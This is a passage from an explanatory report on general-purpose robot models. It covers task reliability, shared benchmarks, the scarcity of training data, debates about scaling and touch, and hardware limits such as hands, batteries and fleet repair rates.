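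This makes long tasks disproportionately hard. If a robot has a one in 1,000 chance of straying at each step and never finds its way back, it will spend an average of about five steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it always recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

One remedy is for an expert to take over when the robot strays and show it how to recover. The recordings then include the awkward positions the robot ends up in. But taking over disrupts the run, and even experts can't easily correct subtle faults such as slowness.

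Reinforcement learning goes further by letting the robot practise. The robot attempts the task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this for an earlier Physical Intelligence model. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.

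Suppose this network predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot has got 70 steps closer in 50 steps, so its movements were better than expected. If the second prediction were 270, the robot would have got only 30 steps closer, which is worse than expected. The researchers label each movement "positive" or "negative" on roughly this basis, and count every human correction as positive. They then train the policy on all the movements with their labels, and set the label to "positive" when the robot works.

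In the table, throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises with both speed and reliability. The last column compares the robot with a version that had not practised.

| Task | Time limit | Success rate after practice | Throughput after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a T-shirt or shorts from a basket, fold and stack | 200 seconds | over 90% | up by about half |
| Fold and stack a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | under 90% | more than doubled |
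| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | over 90% | more than doubled |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | about 90% | doubled |

Practice cut failures roughly in half on the shirt and espresso tasks, adding about 0.3 of a nine. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. With no pauses and the full 200 seconds per attempt, it would have made about 230 attempts. At a 90% success rate, about 23 of them would have failed, which might be acceptable in an office but probably not in a café.

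Practice takes a lot of labour. In each of two rounds, the team collected 600 unaided attempts at the box task and 360 with human corrections. Each attempt took up to ten minutes, so a round took up to 160 hours of robot time. People also had to judge the results and reset the scene.

Practice can be very effective at correcting a known fault. The robot often folded one orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. But the shirt always started flat in the same position, so this result is weak evidence of how well the robot would fold other shirts.

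### New homes and new combinations of skills

*π0.5* (2025) describes Physical Intelligence's tests of an earlier model in three real homes that were not in its training data. Robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts per task. Many tasks took two to five minutes. The researchers scored the share of steps completed and reported that the robots succeeded consistently.

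The researchers also trained versions of the model on mobile-robot recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the mock homes themselves, so unfamiliar rooms were apparently no longer the main obstacle for these tasks. Some failures still came from unfamiliar objects, such as an odd drawer handle. Others could have happened in any room, such as when an arm blocked the camera's view of a spill or the robot opened and closed the same drawer several times.

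A harder test is a task the robot has never practised, which it must do by combining skills it learned from other tasks. Ai and colleagues say that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot. The failure rate therefore at least doubles, and may quadruple, when the task or the robot is new.

The best-known example is cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. When staff told the robot only to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and did part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". After the researchers trained the planning model on those spoken instructions, the robot could do the task on its own about as well as with a coach, though nobody had recorded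 new arm movements for it.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the robot's success rate. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*, researcher Lucy Shi said that an early air-fryer experiment had a 5% success rate, which rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task. This is encouraging because rewording a prompt takes far less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations, but a buyer who used the first wording would have had a robot that failed 19 times out of 20.

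It's also hard to tell how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings in which a robot handled an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The model had also learned from pictures and text on the web. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data they can't be sure which tasks are new. They argue that this matters little in practice if users can get a robot to do what they want without recording new data, which seems right.

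Another experiment tested whether π0.7 could use a skill on a different robot. The company had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms, and never on its pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier. π0.7 folded T-shirts with the UR5e arms 80% of the time. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas people controlling the small arms often tilted the gripper.

Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms either, made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the total number of attempts was probably slightly different.) The robot matched people who were working by remote control with no chance to practise, which is impressive but far from matching people who fold with their own hands. The shirts also started flat on the table, so the robot didn't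 have to untangle them.

π0.7 probably matters most to the company because it replaces many specialised models. With no extra training for each task, it matched the success rates of the models that had practised espresso, boxes and laundry, and it was faster at boxes and some of the laundry. It also came close to specially trained models on several of Holson's chores, including the peanut butter sandwich and the self-closing door.

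### What shared tests have found

Shared tests put models from different developers through the same trials, and their results are much less flattering.

RoboArena works by blind comparison. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, set it up at seven universities that all use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses a task and arranges the scene, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The method assumes that each policy has a hidden ability *θ*. In its simplest form, the chance that policy A beats policy B is

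1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*A − *θ*B))

so a policy that is one unit better should win 73% of the time. RoboArena's own formula also allows for tasks that are hard for every policy, or for one policy in particular.

RoboArena's first round compared seven policies in 612 pairings. To check the method, the researchers built a reference ranking by running every policy on every task, which took 4,284 runs. RoboArena's ranking was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test on a fixed set of tasks. Several of the researchers, including Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, also co-wrote Physical Intelligence's papers. The test therefore isn't fully independent of the company, though blind comparison should limit any favouritism.

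Like a medal at the Beijing Games, a RoboArena rank doesn't show how often a robot succeeds.

By 2026, some developers seemed to care enough about their rank to manipulate it. In June, Pertsch (2026) said in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the organisers had seen evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered as evaluators often did not complete their assigned comparisons. This could distort the ranking if they tended to abandon comparisons that were going badly for their own policy. For example, a policy that wins half its comparisons would appear to win 62.5% if its makers dropped two-fifths of its losses. RoboArena now marks models whose rank is based on few comparisons. One of the marked models was from Spirit, a Chinese start-up that was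 competing for first place at the time.

Other tests do publish success rates. RoboChallenge's Table30 is a set of tabletop tasks for real robots, and Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* lists results for three models in February 2026. NVIDIA runs RoboLab, a simulated test whose rankings closely match RoboArena's. Wizwand's *SOTA Robot Manipulation benchmarks and papers with code* gives a leading score on LIBERO, an older simulated test.

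| Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | LangForce | 98.4% |
| RoboChallenge Table30 (real) | DM0 | 37.3% |
| RoboChallenge Table30 (real) | π0.5 | 17.7% |
| RoboChallenge Table30 (real) | π0 | 9% |
| RoboLab (simulated) | π0-FAST | 23.3% (98 of 420) |
| RoboLab (simulated) | GR00T N1.6 | 10% (42 of 420) |
| RoboLab (simulated) | π0 | 6.4% (27 of 420) |

The three RoboChallenge figures fit 300 attempts per model, or ten for each of 30 tasks. π0 dates from October 2024, π0.5 from April 2025 and DM0 from February 2026, so the success rate roughly doubled with each model. That is fast progress, but even DM0 failed at more than three attempts in five. The RoboLab models in the table were near the bottom of the ranking, between 18th and 20th place, so they are a poor guide to the best systems. (GR00T is NVIDIA's own model, so the company at least didn't design the test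 to flatter it.)

A score of 98.4% on LIBERO is mainly a sign that the test has become too easy to distinguish good models. A reader who saw only that figure might think robots had almost mastered handling objects.

### Why success rates don't compare

π0.5 succeeded consistently in strangers' homes according to its makers, yet it failed more than four-fifths of the time on Table30. Both results can be accurate, because a success rate depends on many choices that the people running the test make.

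A robot's measured success depends partly on how the test is scored. If a robot puts eight dishes out of ten in the sink every time, its average progress is 80% but its success rate is zero. In Physical Intelligence's box test, most failures happened because time ran out, so a longer limit would have raised the success rate with no change to the robot. The choice of objects can also make a robot look worse than it is. The company trained its laundry policy on 11 kinds of item but measured it on button-up shirts, one of the hardest, so the robot would probably do better on an ordinary basket of washing.

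How a model is trained makes a large difference to its test score. A model trained on hundreds of demonstrations of one task is likely to do better at it than a model that has to handle 30 tasks with the same training. The single-task score is more useful to a factory with one job, and the 30-task score is more useful to a household.

Many tests are also small. Eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 44% to 97%. Researchers need about 200 attempts with each robot to distinguish reliably between one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 90%.

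Physical conditions can also affect whether a robot succeeds. A VLA turns pictures into movements, so whatever changes the picture can change the movement. If someone moves the camera, the same cup appears in a different part of the image. If the sun comes out, a shadow may look like the edge of a table. A full carton can look exactly like an empty one until the robot lifts it. Laboratories find it very hard to reproduce one another's lighting and layout, and even robots of the same model differ slightly, so Atreya and colleagues designed RoboArena to require matching conditions only within each pair of runs.

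Simulation can separate these effects. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) builds simulated versions of robot tests and then varies surface textures and object positions. This can show which changes a policy tolerates.

More varied training reduces how much such changes hurt performance. Training π0.5 on data from more locations improved its handling of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object, though it improved faster on the familiar ones. Newer models also work better when moved to a different robot. When Ai and colleagues tried tasks recorded on the large UR5e arms on a smaller robot, π0.5 did badly, while its two successors still did well.

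### Moving to a new robot or a new site

Robot bodies differ in reach, weight, grippers and control systems, so the same command can produce different movements. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) use "embodiment gap" to mean the difference between a model that many robots can share and one that works on a particular robot. Even lifting a cup requires a different grip if the hand has a different number of fingers.

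Before a shared model works on a new robot, engineers may have to connect the model's plans to the robot's skills, match its outputs to the robot's controls, make sure the robot touches and grips things with the right force, and decide how the robot will stop safely and recover after a failure. Two models could both reach a 90% success rate on a new robot, one after an afternoon of this work and the other after three months, and the rate alone would not show the difference. Domae and colleagues want researchers to report this work alongside the success rate.

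Three researchers sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the kind of work that mainly remained, and placed none of them under safety and recovery. They take this to mean that safety and recovery has not yet been a central research goal, not that anyone has solved it. The sorting involved a lot of judgement, and all three initially agreed on only 10 of the 21, but most disagreements were about whether controls or contact came first. If a robot drops one shirt in ten, its owner needs to know what the robot will do after dropping it, and there has been little research on that for these models.

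A new site can also require more training, even with the same robot. Developers usually fine-tune the existing model, which means they record demonstrations of the customer's task and train the model further on them. In *FlowEval*, Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026) studied how much fine-tuning data a model needs by training two models on 17 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations of each. If a demonstration takes two minutes, recording 50 takes less than two hours, but recording 500 takes almost 17, so a site with 20 tasks could need more than 300 hours of recording.

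Zhang and colleagues propose a way to estimate the amount in advance. They take a few successful demonstrations from the new site and start the model from random noise, as in ordinary use. They then check whether the model begins to refine the noise in the direction of the movement that the person made. Close agreement suggests that the model has already learned most of what it needs. The check requires no training and no robot, and using a single refinement step is nearly as informative as using all of them.

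Across four families of models, this measure distinguished settings in the training data from new ones, and it correlated with how much each model gained from additional demonstrations. That is promising, but a correlation across 17 simulated tasks is not yet enough for a warehouse manager to work out how many days of recording to pay for. Fine-tuning can also fail. With 500 demonstrations, 29% of the training runs for one model collapsed, and the researchers left those runs out of their analysis.

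Companies adapt their models to new robots and tasks in different ways. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported fine-tuning its Gemini Robotics models for each type of robot. Generalist, a robotics start-up, says its Gen1.5 model can learn a new task with brief extra training. Gen1.5 can also imitate a single demonstration without extra training, but the company found that skills learned this way were more fragile.

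Figure and Skild, which also develop general-purpose robot models, do not report fine-tuning them for particular sites. Zhang and colleagues point out that these companies build their original training data around the settings where their robots will work. Much of the adaptation therefore happens before the model is finished. Only companies that can afford to train their own models have this option.

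Anyone who can't train their own robot model has to adapt someone else's. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through a test version of an online service. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune a model on them, and run it from Physical Intelligence's servers.

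## Why is robot training data scarce, and can the shortage be overcome?

The recordings that Physical Intelligence's customers upload are valuable because similar recordings are rare. A robot that learns by imitation needs recordings that pair what its cameras saw with what its motors did at the same moment. The internet is full of text, pictures and video made for people, but these don't include motor data. A video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard the fingers squeezed or the slight give just before the lid came loose, and there is no log of the person's muscle activity to download.

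### The 100,000-year estimate

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has put a number on the shortage. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images behind a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of teleoperation recordings came to about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. (He meant this as an argument for collecting data differently, and he does expect such robots eventually.)

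A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Thirteen trillion words make roughly 17 trillion tokens, about the size of a large language model's training set at the time.

The weak point of the 100,000-year estimate is how it converts time spent reading into time spent handling things. If a robot looks through four cameras two or three times a second, and its model turns each picture into 250 tokens, a second of its experience comes to about 2,500 tokens, compared with five or six for a second of reading. Counted in tokens, the gap shrinks from 100,000 years to about 220. But this count overstates how much new information the robot gets, because consecutive pictures of, for example, a half-folded towel are nearly identical, while text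 is much less repetitive.

Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs at least as much data as a chatbot, and he thinks it needs much more because physical work is more complex. But VLAs learn what a fridge looks like from internet data, so they need robot data mainly for movement. The estimate is good evidence that robot data are scarce, but we can't use it to predict when there will be enough.

### Recording people

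Teleoperation produces the right kind of data because the robot records its own joints and cameras, but it is slow. An operator who works for eight hours produces eight hours of data, as Goldberg told The Robot Report (*Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025), and every operator needs a robot. Collecting 100,000 years of data this way would take about 440,000 people working full time for a year. At $10 an hour, their wages would total roughly $9 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford but most robotics start-ups could not.

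More money would not improve the quality of the data. A robot that learns by copying an operator is held back by the operator's limitations, and Holson lists several: the operator cannot feel force at the wrist, has no sense of touch, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and is precise to perhaps one to three centimetres, which is enough for handling towels.

Hand-held devices let people record training data without a robot. Generalist gives people simple pincers with a camera attached, which they use to do ordinary work in homes, warehouses and factories. They can feel the objects they handle and move at roughly normal speed. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, and by April 2026 Generalist had more than 500,000.

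Recording 270,000 hours to match this would take about 1,000 people between six months and a year, according to an estimate by Ding Yan of Lumos Robotics cited in Li (2026), *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese article on the company. That is only 270 hours each, so he must expect much of their time to yield nothing usable. The recordings also suit robots with two-fingered grippers better than robots with hands.

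Video from a camera worn on the head or body is cheaper still. Figure, the humanoid maker, pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs for a collection called Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that contributors were uploading 30 minutes of video every second and had earned $15 million in the first four months. If uploads never ran faster than that, Figure paid at least $3 per hour of video. Every 1,000 hours includes 116 different environments, more than any laboratory could provide. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) says the upload rate had reached 35 minutes a second by October 2026.

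At that rate, Figure collects about 2,100 years of video each year, before it discards fraudulent, poor and near-duplicate clips. It would need 48 years to collect 100,000 years of video. Figure says it is on a path to collect 100 times as much, which would shorten that to about six months.

However, video contains no motor commands. Goldberg notes that YouTube already holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doesn't expect anyone to work out soon how to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

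Figure's own test suggests that a robot can learn from video of people. In September 2026 the company rented 30 homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered. Its humanoid tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels there using a new model, Helix 2.5. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that to pass, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in the basket, and that a half-made bed or any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The same model without the human video succeeded in 9%.

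That is a large improvement, and it was measured in strangers' homes, where evidence is usually scarce. But the robot had already trained on all three chores in other places, using recordings made for the purpose. The 9% model also had no pretraining, whereas Figure's previous model started from a vision-language model. So the test shows that pretraining on human video is much better than no pretraining, but not how much the video adds to a model that can already recognise objects such as towels.

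### Simulation works for legs, much less for hands

Simulation can supply the volume of data that robots need, but it has not solved the shortage, so volume is only part of the problem. A computer that runs 1,000 simulated robots at normal speed collects 1,000 years of experience a year, and a thousand such computers would collect 100,000 years in about five weeks. The simulator also records every force and motor command.

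This works well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots without further training, even after their joint limits changed.

A walking robot mainly has to predict how its own body will behave, and its makers built that body and can measure it. It touches the world at a few points, usually on firm ground. Domain randomisation of friction, slope and load can cover most real floors, and a robot that misplaces a foot by a centimetre can correct itself with the next step.

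Handling objects has none of these advantages. The edges and surfaces in contact keep changing, objects bend, and friction depends on microscopic roughness that nobody has measured. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The simulator also needs a convincing model of every object, and a kitchen contains hundreds. The resulting simulation looks realistic but is physically wrong, which makes the sim-to-real gap much wider for handling than for walking.

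Some researchers want to train a simulator instead of programming one. This kind of simulator, called a world model, is trained on video to predict how a scene will change. NVIDIA uses one in its DreamGen method. Developers adapt the world model to videos of their robot, then use it to generate videos of the robot doing something it has never done, such as watering flowers. Another model estimates what movements would have produced each video, and the policy trains on the videos paired with these estimates.

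NVIDIA used 50 generated examples per action to teach a robot eight new actions. Success rates averaged 47%, ranging from 15% for moving a computer mouse to 90% for pressing a button. On a set of 12 new tasks, NVIDIA reports success rates of 38.3% for the model that used this data and 13.1% for its predecessor, though the two models also differ in other ways.

Generating video takes computing time instead of labour, and the video can show soft or messy things that are hard to program. But the world model that generates it learns from the same video as other methods, and that video doesn't record force. The model can produce a convincing picture of a hand lifting a full carton without representing the carton's weight, so the movements estimated from that picture will be wrong because they don't account for the weight.

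### Robots at work, and the circle

The best data would come from robots doing the job. They record what their own motors do and handle real objects, and customers help pay for them. Factories have had robots for decades, but Goldberg says factories save little of the data, partly because there is little to learn from a robot that makes the same weld all day.

Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sells machines that sort parcels. Over four years, the machines gathered 22 years of data from more than 100 million packages, or about one package for every seven seconds of data. The machines drop a few packages an hour, and people help out. That drop rate suggests a success rate a little above 99%. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, at an average of 25 miles an hour, amount to more than 1,200 years of driving.

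| Source | Largest reported amount | Does it record the robot's own movements? |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | about 1 year (August 2025) | yes |
| Hand-held pincers | more than 57 years (April 2026) | only the gripper's |
| First-person video | about 2,100 years added per year (October 2026) | no |
| Parcel-sorting robots | 22 years (2025) | yes, for one kind of job |
| Driverless cars | about 1,200 years (June 2026) | yes, but they handle nothing |

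Nobody will buy a general-purpose robot until it is useful, and it can't collect data in customers' homes until they buy it. Goldberg proposes starting with a narrow job in which the objects vary but the task doesn't, and using conventional engineering, such as geometry and motion planning, to make the robot reliable enough to be worth paying for. The data it collects then help it learn related jobs. Ambi, for example, went from sorting parcels to stacking them. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but it has produced working machines. Household tasks such as cooking dinner may still be much harder to reach this way.

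Companies can also ease the shortage by selling robots before they are ready, having remote operators take over when the robots fail, and recording each intervention as training data. Tesla proposes to collect data without relying on customers. In February 2026, Elon Musk described an "Optimus Academy" of at least 10,000 robots, and maybe 20,000 to 30,000, doing "self-play in reality", according to Shaikh (2026), in *Elon Musk Touts 'Optimus Academy' To Train Robots*. Computers mastered the board game Go through self-play, playing against themselves millions of times.

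If each robot practised for 12 hours a day and spent the rest charging, under repair or waiting for someone to tidy up, 10,000 robots would produce 44 million robot-hours a year, or about 5,000 years of experience. They would pass Generalist's half a million hours in just over four days. Twenty thousand robots would take ten years to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience.

At $20,000 each, 10,000 robots would cost $200 million, and the academy would need 1,000 attendants on every shift if each could look after ten robots. Bed-making also has no automatic score, unlike Go, where the rules determine the winner. More hours of practice would not expose the robots to any beds other than the ones Tesla bought. The plan also depends on Tesla building 10,000 robots with hands that survive the practice, and Tesla is still having trouble with the hands.

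### Does more data predictably make better robots?

Companies spend so much on language models partly because of scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power or size. In November 2025, Generalist reported one for robots:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

Here *D* is the amount of pretraining data, *L* is the model's error on a task after further training on that task, and *D*c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the data would cut the error by about 21%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times the data.

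The researchers pretrained models on different portions of their 270,000 hours, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. Error fell on all 16 as the pretraining data grew. But a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) soon stopped improving, while models with six or seven billion continued to improve.

The error here is the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement a person made. This is reasonable to measure, but it is different from reliability. A robot can have a large error and still succeed, for example by reaching round the left of a mug when the person went right. It can also break a glass by letting go a tenth of a second early, even if its error is small because it otherwise copied the person to the millimetre.

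Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more pretraining raised the average success rate. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, needed the full pretraining set plus more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

Its next model, GEN-1, needed only about an hour of robot data per task. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for the older model and 19% with no pretraining. These averages match its figures for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. One robot folded 200 boxes in a row, which supports a failure rate below 1.5% if the company didn't pick its best run. Another packed 1,800 blocks. These results are unusually good for learned policies, but Generalist says that not every task it tried reached this level.

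Scaling can't explain all of the improvement, though. The data had only about doubled since GEN-0, and the company had also added reinforcement learning and changed its training methods.

The follow-up, GEN-1.5, came in August 2026. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. Prediction error was still falling after eight months of pretraining. According to Li, Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, was cautiously optimistic but warned that the result depends on how similar the new tasks are to the model's training data.

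Figure's result is more relevant to customers, because it measured completed chores in unfamiliar homes. Performance rose steadily as the company added more video, but the highest success rate it measured was 56%. Reaching 99% would mean cutting failures 44-fold, from 44% to 1%. If ten times the data cuts failures tenfold, Figure would need 44 times as much data, and it plans to collect 100 times as much. If ten times the data only halves failures, it would need about 290,000 times as much. The case for scale depends on which of these is closer to the truth at high reliability, and neither company has shown that.

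### Would more of the same data be enough?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that the companies are collecting the wrong data. He thinks people designed the inputs that let computers learn speech, images and language, while the usual argument for scale credits huge amounts of data, with little help from human theories. Speech recognition uses sound-processing methods that engineers developed for the telephone network to keep what a listener needs. Image recognition borrowed its structure from studies of how cats and monkeys see. Language models start from writing, which people invented to store speech.

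People can't yet record, send or replay touch in a comparable way. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. If Brooks is right, even a million hours of video of people lighting matches would leave out most of what their fingers were doing.

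His company's warehouse robots compete with humanoids, but his argument doesn't depend on that. The experiment can also be read the opposite way, because the woman still lit the match using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. Touch made her fast and sure, which has more to do with how reliably the task can be done than with whether it can be done at all.

Betting on scale has also produced results. Generalist's 2025 claim that data no longer limited robotics was premature, but its GEN-1 model has since packed phones into cases 100 times in a row. People who record demonstrations with Generalist's pincers can feel what they are doing, so their movements reflect touch even where the recording doesn't. For example, they slow down when a lid sticks, and a model can learn to do the same when it sees a lid stick. This should work when contact has visible effects, but it won't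 help a robot tell a ripe peach from a hard one or notice that a plate is about to slip.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because companies can record touch at scale. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what it touches, while the wearer feels some of the resistance. Such data would be more expensive than phone video and would require touch sensors durable enough for the work.

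A fair test would train two copies of a policy on the same chores, one with touch and one without, and keep adding data to both. If the gap in their performance shrank, Brooks would be wrong that brute force can't make up for a lack of touch. If it didn't, Figure would have to start over on touch, which matters for handling fragile objects such as a wine glass, despite having thousands of years of video.

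## What limits robot hardware and its approval for use near people?

Even with all the data it could use, a robot needs hands that can do what it has learned and work for months without repair. It also needs a battery that lasts a working day, and its maker needs good evidence that it won't hurt anyone nearby.

### Why hands are so hard to build

A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom, the separate ways its joints can bend, and some 17,000 touch receptors. It can carry a full suitcase or pick up a pin, and it usually lasts a lifetime because it repairs itself.

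Some robot hands match or exceed the human hand on a single measure. Newman notes that some have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, and that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, more than a human fingertip has. But nobody has made such tiny sensors survive heavy use, and no robot hand comes close to combining the human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

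The number of joints in a robot hand can also overstate what the hand can do. McKinsey, a consulting firm, points out in *Humanoid robots* that in most robot hands, several joints can only move together. Such a hand can curl its fingers around a bottle but may be unable to roll a screw between finger and thumb.

Improving one measure of a robot hand's performance tends to make another worse, because everything must fit in the same small space. A motor's power is its force multiplied by its speed, so gears that make a finger ten times stronger also make it at least ten times slower. A more powerful motor can provide both strength and speed, but is usually bigger and gives off more heat. Designers can put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as tendons do, but cables stretch and fray. Soft fingertips handle delicate objects better but wear out sooner, and Elon Musk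 has pointed out that robots can't heal as skin does.

A hand with more joints has more parts that can break. Suppose each joint has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. A gripper with one joint then has a 1% chance of failing that month, but a hand with 25 joints has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99^25), and a robot with two such hands will need a repair in about two months out of five. To make the 25-joint hand as reliable as the gripper, engineers would have to cut each joint's failure rate to about 1/25 of what it was.

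### Building Optimus in quantity

Tesla's Optimus shows how these problems grow when a company moves from prototypes to mass production. Tesla planned to build at least 5,000 in 2025. It had completed nearly 1,000 by the end of May, then paused production to revise the design. DigiTimes reported overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and batteries that ran down too soon. Tesla later cut its goal to 2,000 for the rest of the year after finding problems with the hands and arms, according to reports collected by TrendForce.

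Tesla's output of Optimus robots has since risen from a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually 20,000. The same report described fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes. Most of the robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection, and the version Tesla intends to sell still has to meet stricter durability requirements.

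If "several hundred" means about 500, Tesla has to increase production another 40-fold. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company has installed most of a line that could build a million robots a year, but that Musk said in October that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer". The design is still changing. According to Lambert, a Tesla engineer said on the same call that the hand was one of the hardest areas and that the custom gears still raised reliability concerns.

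*Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that Musk said the weakest link in the supply chain determines how many robots Tesla can build. If each part had a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, about 37% of the robots would have no faulty parts (0.9999^10,000). If the chance were one in 100,000, about 90% would have none. Engineers building a prototype can find a bad gear and replace it by hand, but a factory building 20,000 robots a week finishes one about every 30 seconds and has little time for that.

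The hands also have to last. A factory that makes 20,000 robots a week needs 40,000 hands a week. If each hand lasted a year, after the first year Tesla would need another 40,000 a week to replace worn-out hands on robots already at work. If each lasted only a month, it would by then need nearly half a million replacements a week. Musk has said that making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use is one of the problems to solve before Tesla delivers it to customers.

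### Batteries and running time

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while a shift lasts eight to 12 hours, according to McKinsey. A bigger battery makes the robot heavier, and storing more energy raises the risk of overheating. The other options are to swap batteries or charge them very fast.

Agility Robotics, an American company whose Digit humanoids move bins in warehouses and factories, has chosen fast charging. It says its new model, Digit 5, runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Running and charging in that cycle, the robot would work 21.8 hours a day, consistent with the company's target of more than 20 hours (Ticong, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, 2026).

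If Agility meets this target, a robot could work a full shift even if each charge doesn't last long. But it would charge 14 or 15 times a day. A battery good for 2,000 charges would then last about four and a half months, and fast charging generally makes batteries wear out sooner. The charger must also supply at least ten times the robot's average power use, so a warehouse with hundreds of robots may need a larger electricity supply.

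Much of a robot's energy goes to its actuators, the motors and gears that move its joints. McKinsey says actuators lag far behind muscle in force for their size and in how quickly they respond. A motor uses power even while holding a box still, unless a brake or the gearing takes the load. All of that holding power becomes heat, which rises with the square of the force, so a box twice as heavy can produce four times as much. A robot that lifts a heavy box easily in a one-minute video may therefore have to slow down or pause after an hour of the same work.

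### How many repairs would a large fleet need?

Engineers measure how often machines break down by the mean time between failures, which is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. For a fleet,

repairs per day = (robots × hours worked per day) / mean time between failures

Suppose a company wants to keep 1,000 robots running for 20 hours a day. Each repair takes a technician two hours, and the robot is out of service for a day while it waits for parts and testing. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

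| Mean time between failures | Repairs per day | Technicians per day, on eight-hour shifts | Spare robots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours (5 days) | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| 600 hours (1 month) | 33 | 8 or 9 | 33 |
| 7,300 hours (1 year) | about 3 | 1 | about 3 |

A robot that breaks down once a month seems reasonably dependable to someone who owns one, but someone who owns 1,000 needs a repair shop. Even if each robot went six months between missteps, as Moravec's customers wanted, the fleet would have five or six failures a day.

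Parts in robots that start work in the same week tend to wear out at around the same time, so failures are less spread out than the averages suggest. If 1,000 new robots have hands that last about a month, the company may have almost no hand failures for three weeks and then several hundred in a few days.

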